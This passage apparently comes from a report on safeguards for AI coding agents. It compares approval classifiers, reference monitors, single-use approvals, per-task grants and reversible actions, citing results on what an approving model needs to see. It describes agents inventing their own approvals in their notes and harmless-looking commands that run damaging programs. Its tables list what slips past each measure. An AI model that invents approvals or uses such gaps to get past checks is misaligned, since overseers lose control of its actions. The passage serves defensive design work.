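Hiding the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier also hides useful explanations. Researchers do not seem to have measured this drawback directly. Wu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a damaging program. They varied what the approving model could read, then counted the tasks that ended in harm and the harmless versions in which the model blocked the command.

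| What the approving model read | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The command and its observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Seeing more of the conversation made the model safer but also more suspicious. When the model had information about what the command had done, it needed none of the conversation. A checker with better evidence might therefore lose little by ignoring the agent's notes. But these tasks tested only whether a command was destructive. They didn't test whether anyone had asked for it, which a checker can judge only from the user's real messages.

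Taking the notes away from the agent itself would be far more disruptive, because the agent would have to repeat its work after every interruption. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 25% often lost progress when the agent's context reset unexpectedly. A harness can avoid most of this disruption by letting the agent read its notes while preventing the reference monitor from accepting them as approval.

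### Stalled unattended runs

Many people use agents so that work can continue while they sleep. An agent that needs a single-use approval overnight has to wait until someone wakes up, and repeated refusals from auto mode's classifier can end a job if nobody is there to answer. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one refusal. But one refusal rarely needs to end a session, since the agent can look for another way to do the task.

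YoloFS denies an access request if nobody answers it within a time limit. The agent can then continue, but it may lack a file it needs. Granting unanswered requests by default would keep more jobs running, but it would give the agent access that nobody had approved.

People can avoid many of these stalls by having unattended work end in a result they can reject. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has research agents work overnight and deliver proposed code changes for people to review in the morning. An agent that invents an approval overnight can then produce a bad proposal but can't merge it, as long as it has no other way to change the shared code. The company may still lose a night's work, because every later step could depend on a decision that nobody made.

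### Comparing the measures

The table compares five measures that a harness can combine. The judgements about self-injection are partly inferred, because most of the tests used attackers, planted commands or damaging programs. For example, a harness for an agent that edits code overnight and publishes the result might make file changes reversible, check shell commands with a classifier, and require a single-use approval for publication.

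| Measure | What it stops when the agent misleads itself | What still gets through | When the cost is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing tools | Any action that needs access the agent doesn't have, however often its notes approve the action | Misuse of the remaining tools, and anything the agent can do through a shell instead | When the task never needs the tool, as with a proofreader that has no reason to publish |
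| Per-task grants | Actions outside the tools, targets and time limit set for the task | Actions inside the grant that the user wanted to decide on later, and mistakes in the grant itself | For repeated tasks that can share a policy, and for access to money or private data |
| Single-use approvals | An invented or outdated "yes", or a change to the action after the user approved it | Actions that the user approves without reading | For a few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and publication, when someone is available to answer |
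| Classifier review | Many actions that the user's own messages don't support | Actions that seem to fit a vague request, and false approvals that the harness labels as the user's | For long sessions with varied commands, especially if the user would otherwise switch off the prompts |
| Reversible actions | Permanent loss of files, if the agent or the user notices the mistake before saving the changes | Published text, sent messages, leaked secrets, and bad changes that the user accepts | For open-ended or unattended work on files, where asking about each edit would take too long |
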